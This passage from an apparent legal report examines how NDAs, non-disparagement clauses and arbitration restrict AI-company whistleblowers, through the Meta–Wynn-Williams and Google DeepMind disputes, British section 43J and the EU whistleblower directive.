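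### Demand letters

A company cannot dismiss someone who has already left, so it often begins by sending a letter. In it, the company usually quotes the contract, demands that the former employee stop talking and return any documents, and sets a deadline. Lawyers can write the letter in an afternoon, and the company need not prove anything to send it. The letter has no legal force of its own, but the recipient will probably have to pay a lawyer to find out whether the threat is serious.

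Meta's dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy, began with a letter to her publishers, Macmillan and its imprint Flatiron Books. In the letter, sent on 6 March 2025, five days before her memoir *Careless People* came out, Meta warned the publishers that they might be liable for defamation and demanded to review the book before publication. The letter did not mention her contract, according to Wynn-Williams's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The publishers went ahead with publication.

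A company that sends a letter threatening someone over a tip to the SEC could itself break the law under the SEC's Rule 21F-17. A threatening letter about a newspaper interview would not normally carry that risk.

### Private arbitration

In arbitration, the parties pay a private arbitrator to decide the dispute instead of a judge. A company can use arbitration only if the employee agreed to it. The company files a demand with a body such as the American Arbitration Association, which appoints the arbitrator. A court can set aside the arbitrator's decision only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and not for an ordinary mistake about the law.

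Meta fired Wynn-Williams in August 2017, and she signed a separation agreement with an arbitration clause. She also promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its officers or its employees, and Meta made a similar promise about her. Her promise had an exception for good-faith opinions she gave in later jobs, so long as they were not disparaging.

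Meta and Wynn-Williams disagree about how freely she signed. Meta's lawyers say she agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that she signed under duress, because Meta would not otherwise let her claim back more than $300,000 in business expenses she had paid herself or keep health cover for her family. She had been seriously ill since giving birth, and she says Meta never repaid the expenses.

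If Meta did pay $780,000, its agreement avoids one weakness of OpenAI's 2024 exit papers, which offered people little beyond units they had already earned. The mutual promise also helps Meta, but it lets Wynn-Williams argue that Meta broke its own promise. In the days around publication, Meta's communications director posted that she "was fired for poor performance and toxic behavior". Meta could reply that she broke the agreement first by writing the book.

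Before the memoir appeared, Wynn-Williams filed whistleblower complaints with the SEC in April 2024 and the Department of Justice in March 2025. Her agreement barred her from collecting money from a claim that a government agency brought on her behalf. This term resembles the waiver for which the SEC penalised Monolith. Meta based its arbitration on the non-disparagement clause and sought to stop the book.

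### The emergency order

Ordinary arbitration is slow. Meta filed its demand on 7 March 2025, and the arbitrator deciding the case scheduled the main hearing for October 2026, about 19 months later. An emergency order can restrain someone in the meantime. To get one, the company must show, as it would for a court injunction, that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause it irreparable harm. Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, an emergency arbitrator takes up such a request within about one business day.

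Meta got its order on Wednesday 12 March, the day after a hearing that Wynn-Williams did not attend. She says Meta sent notice only to an address it knew she had stopped using years before, but reached her at a current address once it had the order. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025), the emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, found that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without the order.

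The order required her to stop promoting the book, to stop publishing or distributing it as far as she could control that, to make no more disparaging, critical or detrimental comments about Meta, and to retract earlier ones. It also covered her lawyers and agents. She argues that it left out the contract's exception for opinions given in her professional work. Gowen did not decide whether the book was true, and the non-disparagement clause did not require him to.

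On 18 March Wynn-Williams asked him to withdraw the order, and he refused on 31 March. According to her, his decision suggested that she could not hold "informal discussions with legislators in the United States and Europe", because the legislators might repeat her allegations in public. On 9 April she testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about Meta's dealings with China and what it had told Congress. Meta later requested sanctions over her appearances at public events, not her testimony.

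Gowen's distinction is a problem for anyone who wants to warn a legislature, because a senator often decides whether to hold a hearing after staff have spoken privately with a witness. If an NDA or a non-disparagement clause can prevent that conversation, protection for formal testimony may come too late. According to Pan Macmillan's *Careless People author Sarah Wynn Williams sues Meta*, the order has also kept Wynn Williams from engaging with the British Parliament.

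The order's vagueness has caused more trouble than its length. Wynn-Williams spoke about AI and digital warfare at events in early 2026, after telling the organisers that she could not mention Meta or the book. In March, Meta sought sanctions of $1,500 for each alleged violation, plus its legal fees and her income from the events. It argued that she was promoting the book, partly because other people at the events had sold or discussed it. The new arbitrator warned her that she would breach the order if she chose to appear at an event knowing that the book would be on sale and that her presence would probably help to sell it.

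At the Hay Festival in Wales that May, Wynn-Williams asked the organisers not to sell the book and then sat on stage in silence. Press coverage of her silence reportedly raised sales, and in June Meta asked for further sanctions. Wynn-Williams calls the request an attempt to remove her from public life. In Meta's view, she had agreed not to damage the company and was still finding ways to draw attention to a book it considers false.

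### Why the publisher could go ahead

Meta had also asked the emergency arbitrator to stop publication. Macmillan attended the hearing to argue that he had no jurisdiction over the publishers because they had not signed the separation agreement, and he agreed. An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' consent, which a court does not need. The book topped the New York Times bestseller list while its author could not promote it.

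A company that did not sign the contract may still have to arbitrate if it controls the person who did, acts as their agent, or claims rights under the same contract. Macmillan was an independent business that had its own contract with the author and was not relying on her agreement with Meta.

Meta could still have sued the publishers in court. To win a defamation claim, it would have had to prove that the book made false statements and, because Meta is so prominent, very probably that the publishers knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The First Amendment would also have made a judge very reluctant to block a book before publication. According to Wynn-Williams, Meta has not brought a defamation claim.

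Arbitration binds only those who agree to it, which also limits what a company can do about a report to the authorities. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that an employee's arbitration agreement did not prevent the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission from suing the employer, because the agency had never agreed to arbitrate. If the test engineer told a newspaper and California's Attorney General about the skipped test, an arbitrator could order the engineer to stop talking, but could not order the newspaper to drop its story or the Attorney General to close the investigation.

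### Agreed damages per breach

Under an agreed damages clause, also called a liquidated damages clause, the employee agrees in advance to pay a fixed sum for each breach. The company then has to prove only that the breach took place, not how much money it lost. In the arbitration, Meta is asking for $50,000 for each violation of the non-disparagement clause, as well as compensatory and punitive damages and a share of the book's proceeds.

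Ten statements at $50,000 each would come to $500,000. If all ten also violated the emergency order, Meta's requested sanctions of $1,500 each would add $15,000, for a total of $515,000 before legal fees. Sixteen statements at $50,000 each would come to $800,000, more than the payout Meta says Wynn-Williams received. These figures are illustrative because no public ruling has determined how many times, if at all, she broke the agreement.

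When a contract sets damages per breach, the total depends on how an arbitrator counts breaches. The arbitrator could treat each criticism, each interview or a whole book as one breach, so the same conduct might cost $50,000 or several million. Someone who cannot predict the count may decide to say nothing.

Under California law, a court or arbitrator can refuse to award a fixed sum that bore no reasonable relationship to the harm the parties could have expected when they signed, as the state's Supreme Court explained in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998). Wynn-Williams could argue that the sum is a penalty because Meta would charge the same $50,000 for a remark at a dinner party as for a chapter in a bestseller. Meta could answer that damage to a reputation is difficult to measure, which is the usual reason for agreeing on a figure. She would have the burden of proof. Even if the clause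 is valid, Meta should not normally recover both the fixed sum and ordinary damages for the same loss.

Agreed damages work more slowly than an emergency order because the former employee owes nothing until an arbitrator or a court awards them. But the employee faces the threat of damages from the first statement, and that threat can grow for as long as the case lasts.

### The dispute in late 2026

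On 25 June 2026 Wynn-Williams sued Meta in federal court in California, asking the court to cancel the emergency order and stop the arbitration. She argues that the association's rules let an arbitrator grant only what a court could, and that no court could lawfully have banned so much speech without a finding that it was unprotected. The arbitrator handling the main case had acknowledged in April that the order might raise First Amendment concerns, but he did not rule on them.

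She also relies on a 2022 federal law that lets people with sexual harassment claims avoid arbitration clauses they signed before the dispute arose. Her book accuses her former supervisor, Joel Kaplan, of harassing her. It is open to argument whether a dispute about a memoir counts as a harassment dispute, and whether this one arose in 2017 or in 2025. In another Meta case, a federal judge in Manhattan interpreted the law strictly and sent a former employee's retaliation claims to arbitration because the employee had not adequately alleged harassment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025). The test engineer could not use this law, because that complaint is about a biological weapons test.

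Two of her arguments could help employees with other kinds of complaint. The first is that she relied on Meta's 2022 statement to shareholders that it did not enforce non-disparagement clauses that stopped people from discussing unlawful conduct at work. If she wins on this point, former staff of AI companies would be able to rely more on similar public assurances. The second is that the agreement was an unfair labour practice. In her complaint, she stresses that she could not hire people or approve budgets on her own judgement, presumably because federal labour law does not protect supervisors.

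Meta strongly disputes Sarah Wynn-Williams's book and describes her lawsuit as a ploy to sell more copies. The two sides argued before a federal judge in August. On 27 November the emergency order still prevented her from talking about the book, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. No federal court decision or result from the arbitration hearing planned for October is publicly known.

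### Loss of equity

A company can take back equity only if its share plan or separation agreement allows it. How quickly it can act depends largely on who holds the shares. Vested stock in a public company such as Meta is normally in the employee's own brokerage account, so the company would have to sue or go to arbitration to recover it, and the employee could keep the stock during the case.

Units in a private company may exist only in that company's records. Under OpenAI's 2023 equity terms, the company could reduce a member's units to zero after removing that person for cause. OpenAI has since promised former employees that it will not cancel vested units. It is not publicly known what happened to the equity of the three researchers the company fired in 2026. If a company canceled the test engineer's units this way, the engineer would have to bring a case and pay for it, quite possibly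 in private arbitration and without a salary.

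## British law and the Google DeepMind clauses

Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* makes any term of an agreement between a worker and an employer void "in so far as" it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. This one section gives workers in Britain much of the protection that American employees have to piece together from state statutes, federal rules and judges' views of public policy. Parliament added it in 1998. It covers England, Wales and Scotland, and Northern Ireland has a similar law.

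### What section 43J does to a contract

Section 43J applies to the contract a worker signs on joining and to any later agreement, including a settlement in which the worker drops a claim. A departing engineer who took £500,000 for a promise of total silence could still make a protected disclosure, because the amount paid makes no difference.

The words "in so far as" mean that the worker, like the Oklahoma surveyors in *Lachman*, is released from the promise for one disclosure only and must otherwise keep it.

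The act uses the same definition of a protected disclosure for dismissals and for contracts. Firing someone mainly for making such a disclosure is unfair dismissal, and an employer cannot use the contract to stop the disclosure. British employees are therefore less exposed than many Americans to the risk that a statute forbids the employer from firing them but does not clearly forbid it from suing them over the disclosure.

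Former workers can rely on the section too. Section 230 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* defines both employees and workers to include people whose employment has ended. In *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013), the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that a person can make a protected disclosure after leaving the job. SB 53, by contrast, does not mention former employees.

People who test a company's models from outside have less protection. The act extends the definition of "worker" to agency staff and some contractors, but a METR researcher who signs an NDA with an AI company usually works for METR. Section 43J covers agreements between workers and their own employers, so it would probably not apply to that NDA.

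In Britain, a company breaks no rule just by putting an overbroad confidentiality clause in its contracts. Unlike the SEC, no British regulator fines employers for the wording. However, the Solicitors Regulation Authority can discipline a lawyer who drafts an NDA that improperly discourages reports of wrongdoing.

### Which reports qualify

To qualify for protection, a worker must disclose information and reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show at least one of the failures on a statutory list. The list includes crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, damage to the environment and deliberate concealment of any of these. It also includes danger to "the health or safety of any individual", whether past, present or likely.

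British law lists danger to health or safety separately from breach of a legal obligation, so a worker can report a danger that breaks no law. That would help the test engineer in version B a lot. An engineer in London would not have to meet SB 53's thresholds for casualties or property damage.

Version A would also qualify, even though the company's false safety report breaks a Californian statute. Under the British act, it does not matter where the failure took place or which country's law applies to it.

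In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a worker who reasonably believes someone has committed a crime keeps the protection even if no such crime exists. An engineer who reasonably but mistakenly thought SB 53 required the missing test would also keep it.

The public-interest requirement, which Parliament added in 2013, should be easy to meet in a case about weapons. In *Chesterton v Nurmohamed* (2017), the Court of Appeal found that an estate agent's complaint about accounts that affected the bonuses of about 100 managers met it. The worker doesn't need a noble motive. Since 2013, bad faith can reduce a worker's compensation, but it no longer removes the protection. American trade secret immunity has a stricter requirement on motive.

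The word "likely" is a bigger obstacle in version B. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a suspected breach of law, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as requiring more than a possibility. A company would argue that a missing test shows only that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. The engineer could answer that the public is in danger now, much as passengers are on a bus with unchecked brakes. That answer is reasonable if the previous model had come close to failing the test, but much weaker if every earlier model had been useless to someone planning a poisoning.

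The worker must also convey facts. In *Cavendish Munro v Geduld* (2010), the Employment Appeal Tribunal gave the example of a complaint that hospital wards had gone uncleaned for two weeks, and contrasted it with a statement that the hospital was ignoring health and safety rules, which gives no specific facts. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal warned against treating "information" and "allegations" as opposites, since a statement can be both. It still required enough specific facts to show one of the listed failures.

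British whistleblowing law has two exclusions that matter to AI staff. It doesn't protect a disclosure if the worker commits a crime by making it, so an engineer who revealed British defence information in breach of the Official Secrets Act could lose protection. It also usually doesn't protect someone who discloses a fact they learned while giving the company legal advice.

### From manager to regulator to newspaper

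A report on a qualifying subject is a protected disclosure only if the worker makes it to a permitted recipient. The worker can report to their employer, or to a lawyer while seeking legal advice, without meeting any further conditions.

If the company authorises a procedure for reporting to someone outside it, a qualifying report made under that procedure counts as a report to the employer. For example, if the company's policy let safety staff raise concerns with METR, the engineer could tell METR about the skipped test under the same undemanding conditions that apply to telling a manager. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 have asked for written rules about outside organisations, and in Britain such rules could give staff legal protection as well as clarity.

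A worker who reports to a regulator must reasonably believe that the information and any allegation in it are "substantially true", and that the subject falls within the regulator's listed responsibilities. The government keeps a list of "prescribed persons" and the matters each one handles. The Information Commissioner, for example, is listed for data protection. Members of the House of Commons are listed for any matter that another body on the list handles, so a worker can often speak privately to an MP on the same terms as to a regulator. In the United States, it is much less clear whether section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect a private conversation with one member of Congress.

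The engineer would find it difficult to choose a regulator to tell about the skipped test. Britain has no general AI regulator comparable to its financial or nuclear ones. The Health and Safety Executive is responsible for some dangers that work poses to the public, and the engineer could reasonably try it, but its inspectors have far more experience with factories than with language models.

A journalist, a campaign group or an uninvited evaluator is harder to justify. The worker must reasonably believe the report is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must meet one of three conditions:

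- they reasonably believe the employer will punish them for telling the employer or a regulator;
- there is no prescribed person for the subject, and they reasonably believe that the employer would probably conceal or destroy evidence;
- they have already disclosed substantially the same information to the employer or a regulator.

Even then, making the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the failure is, whether it is continuing, and what anyone did about an earlier report. It also considers whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else, such as a customer.

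Suppose the engineer told the head of testing about the missing test on 1 March and asked again in April, and the model was still on sale without the test in June. The engineer would have met the third condition and have a fair case for speaking to a newspaper, provided the story left out the test questions. The interview would be much harder to defend if the company had taken the model down in March to run the test. An engineer who sold the story would fail the condition on personal gain, whatever the company had done, and a paid memoir could raise the same problem.

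The act relaxes these conditions for a failure of "an exceptionally serious nature". The worker then need not report internally first or show a fear of punishment, but the disclosure must still be reasonable, which depends particularly on who receives it. Help with a biological weapon is surely serious enough if the danger is real. The engineer in version B would again have to explain how a missing test result shows that the danger is real.

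In *43J*, the whistleblowing charity Protect calls the section an important protection but "not a magic bullet", and warns that wider disclosures, such as those to the media, are generally much harder to protect. A worker who goes to a newspaper has to satisfy several tests that a tribunal will apply only afterwards. American employees who rely on public policy face the same uncertainty.

### The public-interest defence to breach of confidence

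British judges excused some disclosures long before Parliament passed its whistleblower law. An employer can sue over leaked secrets for breach of confidence even without a contract, and it can also sue a newspaper that publishes them. The defendant can argue that the public interest justified the disclosure. People who are not workers can use this defence, as can workers who fail one of the whistleblower law's tests.

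In *Initial Services v Putterill* (1968), the sales manager of a laundry company resigned, took documents with him and gave information to the Daily Mail. He alleged that laundry firms had agreed to keep prices up without registering the agreement as the law then required. He also alleged that the company had misled customers by blaming a price rise on a new tax. The Court of Appeal refused the company's request to strike out his defence before trial.

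Earlier judges had described an exception to confidentiality for crime and fraud. Lord Denning extended it to any misconduct that ought to be disclosed in the public interest. He thought the recipient should normally have a proper interest in the information, such as the police for a crime or the registrar for an unregistered price agreement. He accepted, however, that some misconduct could justify going to the press. He added that selling the information, or disclosing it out of spite, would be a different matter. Parliament's later conditions for media disclosures follow much of this reasoning.

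The engineer in version A could rely on *Putterill*, because the company published a false report. The engineer in version B has a better precedent in *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1985). Lion Laboratories made the Intoximeter, a machine that British police used to measure alcohol on drivers' breath. Two former employees gave the Daily Express internal documents that raised doubts about its accuracy. The company got a court order stopping the paper from using the documents.

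The Court of Appeal lifted the order. The judges rejected Lion Laboratories' argument that the defence required misconduct by the company. They held that the public had a serious interest in the documents because an inaccurate machine could lead to a driver's conviction, even though nobody had proved a wrongful conviction. The Home Office was the natural official body to tell, but it had approved the machine, so telling it alone might have achieved little.

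The public relies on dangerous-capability tests, as it did on the breath machine, without being able to inspect them. But the documents in *Lion Laboratories* contained evidence that the machine might be inaccurate, whereas the engineer knows only that a test never took place. Both British cases were also decided before trial, so neither established that the employees would have won. The judges in *Putterill* held that the defence was arguable, and those in *Lion Laboratories* held that it was strong enough to let the newspaper publish.

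A signed NDA makes the defence harder. In *ABC v Telegraph Media Group* (2018), the Court of Appeal temporarily stopped the Daily Telegraph from publishing allegations of harassment against a businessman. Two days later Lord Hain named the businessman, Philip Green, in the House of Lords, where parliamentary privilege protected Hain from a lawsuit. Five complainants had signed settlements after taking independent legal advice, and the judges gave weight to the public interest in keeping such agreements. The settlements also left the complainants free to report to the authorities, which weakened the newspaper's case. An AI company whose NDA permits reports to regulators could make the same point about an engineer who went to the press.

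The defence also gives little protection against a non-disparagement clause. It excuses the disclosure of confidential information, but a former employee who harshly criticises a widely reported contract discloses none. The company would sue for breach of the clause, and the employee would have to rely on section 43J, a general public policy argument or the European right to free expression. This distinction became important at Google DeepMind in October 2026.

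### Liguori's resignation

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined Google DeepMind in London in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. While on maternity leave, she became increasingly concerned about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Liguori returned in August 2025, wrote to her immediate colleagues about the project and asked to discuss it at a team meeting. A senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and says the company deleted those that contained the word "genocide".

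In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees, including Liguori, had signed a petition against the deal. She stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). On 20 October she formally resigned and published a letter urging her colleagues to "stay human".

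Liguori spoke to reporters although her contract forbade her to criticise the company for the rest of her life. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but that being sued by Google was "different". She also made the terms of the employment agreement public. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Liguori looked into other companies' contracts and found no leading AI lab with a clause as restrictive. Her finding may be right about current contracts, but OpenAI's exit papers also had no end date until the company withdrew them in 2024.

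Her complaint was about present military uses of AI, not about a model escaping control or helping a terrorist, but the clause covered both kinds of concern. Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026) reproduces a 21 October post in which the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch wrote that staff were afraid to speak about AI safety as well as warfare because of their contracts. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that a second DeepMind researcher resigned over military work that month, and that the two departures led British colleagues to check their own contracts for the clause.

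The Washington Post reported the resulting protest on 3 November. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees had joined an internal discussion of the clause and that some compared it to George Orwell's "1984". Many had accepted the clause as a condition of employment. That gives Google a firmer basis than OpenAI had for its exit papers, because a salary is clearly something of value.

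### What Google promised

Google responded within days. An executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving, and a spokesperson told the Washington Post that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". The company also began leaving the clause out of new contracts but did not change existing ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

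According to International Business Times UK, the change for new staff ends restrictions after employment. An engineer hired in December 2026 may therefore still have to avoid public criticism while employed, but can speak freely after leaving. A colleague hired in 2023 still has a lifelong promise in the contract and depends on the executive's assurance.

That assurance has some legal force. Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, an English court can stop a company from breaking a clear promise not to enforce its rights if someone has relied on the promise and breaking it would be unfair. A former employee who gave an interview in December 2026 because of Google's statement would have a good defence if sued over it. But a company can usually withdraw such a promise for the future by giving reasonable notice. If new management did so in 2030, the same person might have to stop talking.

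A signed release would remove that risk, and few employees would refuse one, since the change would benefit them. Steinhorn reported on 1 December that Google DeepMind was looking into amending existing contracts retroactively. It is not publicly known to have done so, or to have taken any action against Liguori.

Google's statement also concerned criticism, and reports of it do not mention confidential information. A former test engineer can rely on the statement when calling DeepMind reckless, but revealing that DeepMind skipped a particular test may break the engineer's separate promise of secrecy. To defend that disclosure, the engineer would need to rely on section 43J or the public-interest defence.

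About 1,200 London employees were due to vote on whether a union should negotiate for them. The organisers mainly want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, but a union could also press for a release. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind holds that compulsory negotiations would cover only matters such as holiday pay and hours. If DeepMind is right, it would not have to bargain over the right to refuse work or a non-disparagement clause.

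### Which criticisms section 43J would cover

Section 43J cancels the clause for some of what Google's researchers want to say but leaves it in force for the rest, so Google's assurance matters more than it would if the section covered everything.

A statement about a specific danger is most likely to be protected. For example, "The company released this model in September without running the biological weapons test, and its predecessor nearly failed" gives facts about a danger to health. Google could not use the NDA or the non-disparagement clause to stop a researcher from telling a manager this. The researcher could also safely tell a regulator or MP, if the subject fell within the list of prescribed matters. To tell a newspaper, the researcher would also have to meet the conditions about earlier reports, personal gain and reasonableness.

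An objection to military work is more likely to count as a disclosure of information if it includes factual claims. A tribunal would probably find too little information in "Google should not sell AI to armies", which is an opinion about policy. Liguori made factual claims when she told Ette Media that Google's own staff and an outside consultancy had warned the company that the Israeli contract could facilitate human rights violations. She also said the recommendation had been not to provide AI tools. Her claims could tend to show that the company was endangering people's lives, wherever they lived.

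If Google disputed her right to repeat those claims to the press, she could answer that the act protects information the recipient already knows, so earlier news coverage would not by itself defeat her case. She could also say that she had raised Nimbus with colleagues and a manager, although Google could question whether she had told them substantially the same facts. It is less clear whether the act's reference to health or safety covers a customer's use of a product in war. The wording is broad enough, since "any individual" could include someone in Gaza, but a tribunal might hesitate to judge a government's military conduct in an employment case. No British court is known to have decided this question for AI.

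General criticism is the easiest to classify. Liguori told Ette Media that she was "so disgusted by Google" and thought no good technology could come from inside such companies. Section 43J would not protect those remarks, because they disclose no particular failure. Steinhorn quotes her argument that "Criticism is not disparagement". A court might accept that if the contract left "disparagement" undefined and the criticism was measured. It would be less likely to do so if the contract expressly barred negative opinions, as Steinhorn says it does.

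A researcher can lawfully give a regulator the most damaging facts about a model and still be bound by a promise to Google not to call the company irresponsible. There is some logic in this, because Parliament wanted people to report dangers, not pursue grudges. But warnings about AI often combine facts with judgement. A researcher who reports that the company skipped three tests will want to add that it no longer takes safety seriously, and adding that judgement may breach the contract.

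### New limits on NDAs

Britain is changing its law on NDAs, mostly to protect people from harassment. On 6 April 2026, the Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list of subjects for protected disclosures, according to the UK government's *strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet*. Section 43J now overrides an NDA that would stop a worker from reporting sexual harassment to a permitted recipient. Workers sometimes had this protection before, but only if the complaint fit under another heading, such as breach of a legal obligation.

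The same act creates a broader rule, section 202A, which voids terms that prevent workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination or about how the employer responded. Unlike section 43J, it does not depend on whom the worker tells. Thompsons' *Non-Disclosure Agreements* explains that the rule covers non-disparagement clauses as well as secrecy clauses but exempts "excepted agreements". The UK government's *non disclosure agreements factsheet* describes plans to consult on when that exemption should apply and on whether to extend the rule to agency workers and the self-employed.

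Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* gave September 2027 as the starting date for the limits on NDAs, but on 24 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that they would apply from January. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026), victims of crime will be able to speak to anyone, including the media, even if they have signed an NDA. In new agreements between workers and employers, confidentiality clauses will be void if the worker experiences or witnesses harassment at work. The announcement does not mention discrimination, which section 202A also covers, so it is unclear whether that part will start in January too.

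None of these changes covers an ordinary safety report. The test engineer is not the victim of a crime, and a skipped test is not harassment. Even if managers bullied the engineer for complaining, section 202A would not necessarily apply, because it uses equality law's definition of harassment, which concerns conduct related to characteristics such as sex, race or disability. The engineer could tell a journalist about sexual harassment in the testing team despite the NDA, but would still have to meet the stricter statutory conditions before telling the same journalist about the missing weapons test.

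A bill against SLAPPs, lawsuits intended to intimidate people who speak on matters of public interest, could also help safety whistleblowers indirectly. The House of Commons gave it a second reading, its first main debate, on 27 November. Existing protections cover only cases linked to economic crime. According to the Ministry of Justice's *New protections will stop powerful figures silencing scrutiny* (2026), a judge could dismiss such a lawsuit early if the company failed to show it was likely to win. A defendant who lost would not normally have to pay the company's legal costs.

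The bill would not make any NDA void, and the ministry distinguishes SLAPPs from NDAs. If the contract and the breach were clear, a company might well show that it was likely to win, and its case could then continue. But if the court still classed the lawsuit as a SLAPP, the former employee would not have to pay the company's legal costs, which could easily exceed the damages. That would have reduced the risk that worried Liguori, though she would still have had to pay her own lawyer.

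Bot Mutiny reports that Sarah Wynn-Williams, whom Meta has restrained through arbitration from discussing her memoir, welcomed Burnham's announcement in the annual Orwell lecture in London but urged him to go much further: "Make it retrospective, ban NDAs, allow people to speak". She argued that parliaments, the press and the courts are outside AI companies and depend on insiders who have signed agreements not to speak.

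Her demand that the change apply to old contracts suits the DeepMind dispute, because section 202A will not apply to agreements people have already signed, and the researchers who protested in November had signed theirs. A retrospective rule would deprive companies of silence they had paid former staff to keep, but Google would lose very little, because it has said it doesn't intend to use its clause against people who leave.

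A complete ban on NDAs is harder to defend because it would release from confidentiality both an engineer who wants to reveal a skipped test and a colleague who wants to give a competitor the model's weights or publish a security flaw. Parliament could address most of the concern about AI by extending section 202A to non-disparagement clauses that block honest criticism of a product's safety, while keeping confidentiality clauses about technical details enforceable. The government has not proposed this.

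## European law on whistleblowing and free expression

Two sets of European rules limit confidentiality clauses. The European Union's whistleblower directive overrides such a clause, but only for reports about breaches of EU law. The European Convention on Human Rights can protect someone who reveals lawful conduct, but a judge must first weigh the public interest against the harm the disclosure causes. Britain has left the EU, so of the two, only the Convention can protect Google DeepMind's staff in London.

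### What an employee can report, and to whom

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* sets minimum standards that member states had to put into national law by December 2021. Employees normally rely on the national law because a court usually cannot apply a directive directly against a private company.

The directive covers breaches of EU law in ten fields, including product safety, public health, consumer protection, personal data and network security. It also covers breaches of internal market rules and breaches that affect the EU's finances. A company commits a breach if it acts unlawfully or defeats the purpose of a rule. For example, if a regulation required a dangerous-capability test and a company ran one with three trivial questions, an employee could report the company even if the test complied with the regulation's wording.

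The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns one of these fields. A reasonable suspicion is enough, even about a breach that has not yet happened but very likely will. The employee's motive does not matter.

Former employees, job applicants, volunteers, the self-employed and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers also qualify for protection. A METR researcher who tests a model under a contract with its developer would therefore have a good claim to it. Outside evaluators mostly lack this protection under British and American laws.

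Companies with 50 or more workers must provide an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Employees can report directly to the national authority responsible for the subject, or to the relevant EU body, without using the internal channel first. An individual member of a parliament is not normally such an authority, so a private conversation with one would probably not count as a report.

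A private message to METR would not normally count either, because METR is neither the employer nor an authority. But companies may appoint an outside organisation to run their internal reporting channel. If the test engineer's employer had appointed METR, the engineer could report the skipped test to it and be fully protected.

### When an employee can go public

Under Article 15, an employee who has reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, can make the information public if nobody took appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

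An employee can go public without making the earlier reports if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage. They can also go public if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or be unlikely to succeed, perhaps because the authority is colluding with the company.

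These conditions are easier to meet than the British ones for media disclosures because they include no separate test of whether speaking was reasonable in all the circumstances. The emergency exception also requires only that the breach "may" be a danger, but there must still be a breach or reasonable grounds to suspect one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, warns that many member states have restricted public disclosure so heavily that it is a last resort.

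### What happens to the contract

Under Article 21 of the EU Whistleblower Directive, an employee who meets the conditions is not "considered to have breached any restriction on disclosure of information", including an NDA. The employee does not have to admit breaching the NDA and ask a judge to excuse it, as Americans do when they rely on public policy. They must, however, have had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach they were reporting. An engineer could easily show this for giving an authority the empty row in the spreadsheet, but not for also publishing the test questions.

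Article 21 also protects employees from liability for obtaining the documents and other information they report, unless obtaining them was a crime in itself, such as hacking. This rule might have made it harder for General Dynamics to sue Mary Cafasso, but it would not have excused her copying thousands of pages that she never sent to any authority.

If the company sues for defamation, breach of secrecy or disclosure of trade secrets, the employee can rely on the report to have the case dismissed. If the company fires an employee who has made a protected report, the court must presume that the dismissal was retaliation unless the company proves it had a proper reason. An American employee must first show that the report contributed to the dismissal.

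Under Article 24, employees cannot sign these rights away in any agreement, including one to arbitrate future disputes. A company could not use a private arbitrator to silence a protected report in the way Meta silenced Sarah Wynn-Williams about her book. Member states must also penalise anyone who hinders a report or tries to, but national law determines whether a company does so merely by putting an overbroad clause in a contract.

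The directive does not override the rules on classified information or on lawyers' duty of confidentiality to clients. It also gives little protection to general criticism. An employee facing a claim under a non-disparagement clause can rely on the directive if they reported a breach, but not if they only called the company reckless.

### The AI Act since August 2026

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, came after the whistleblower directive and provides that the directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*).

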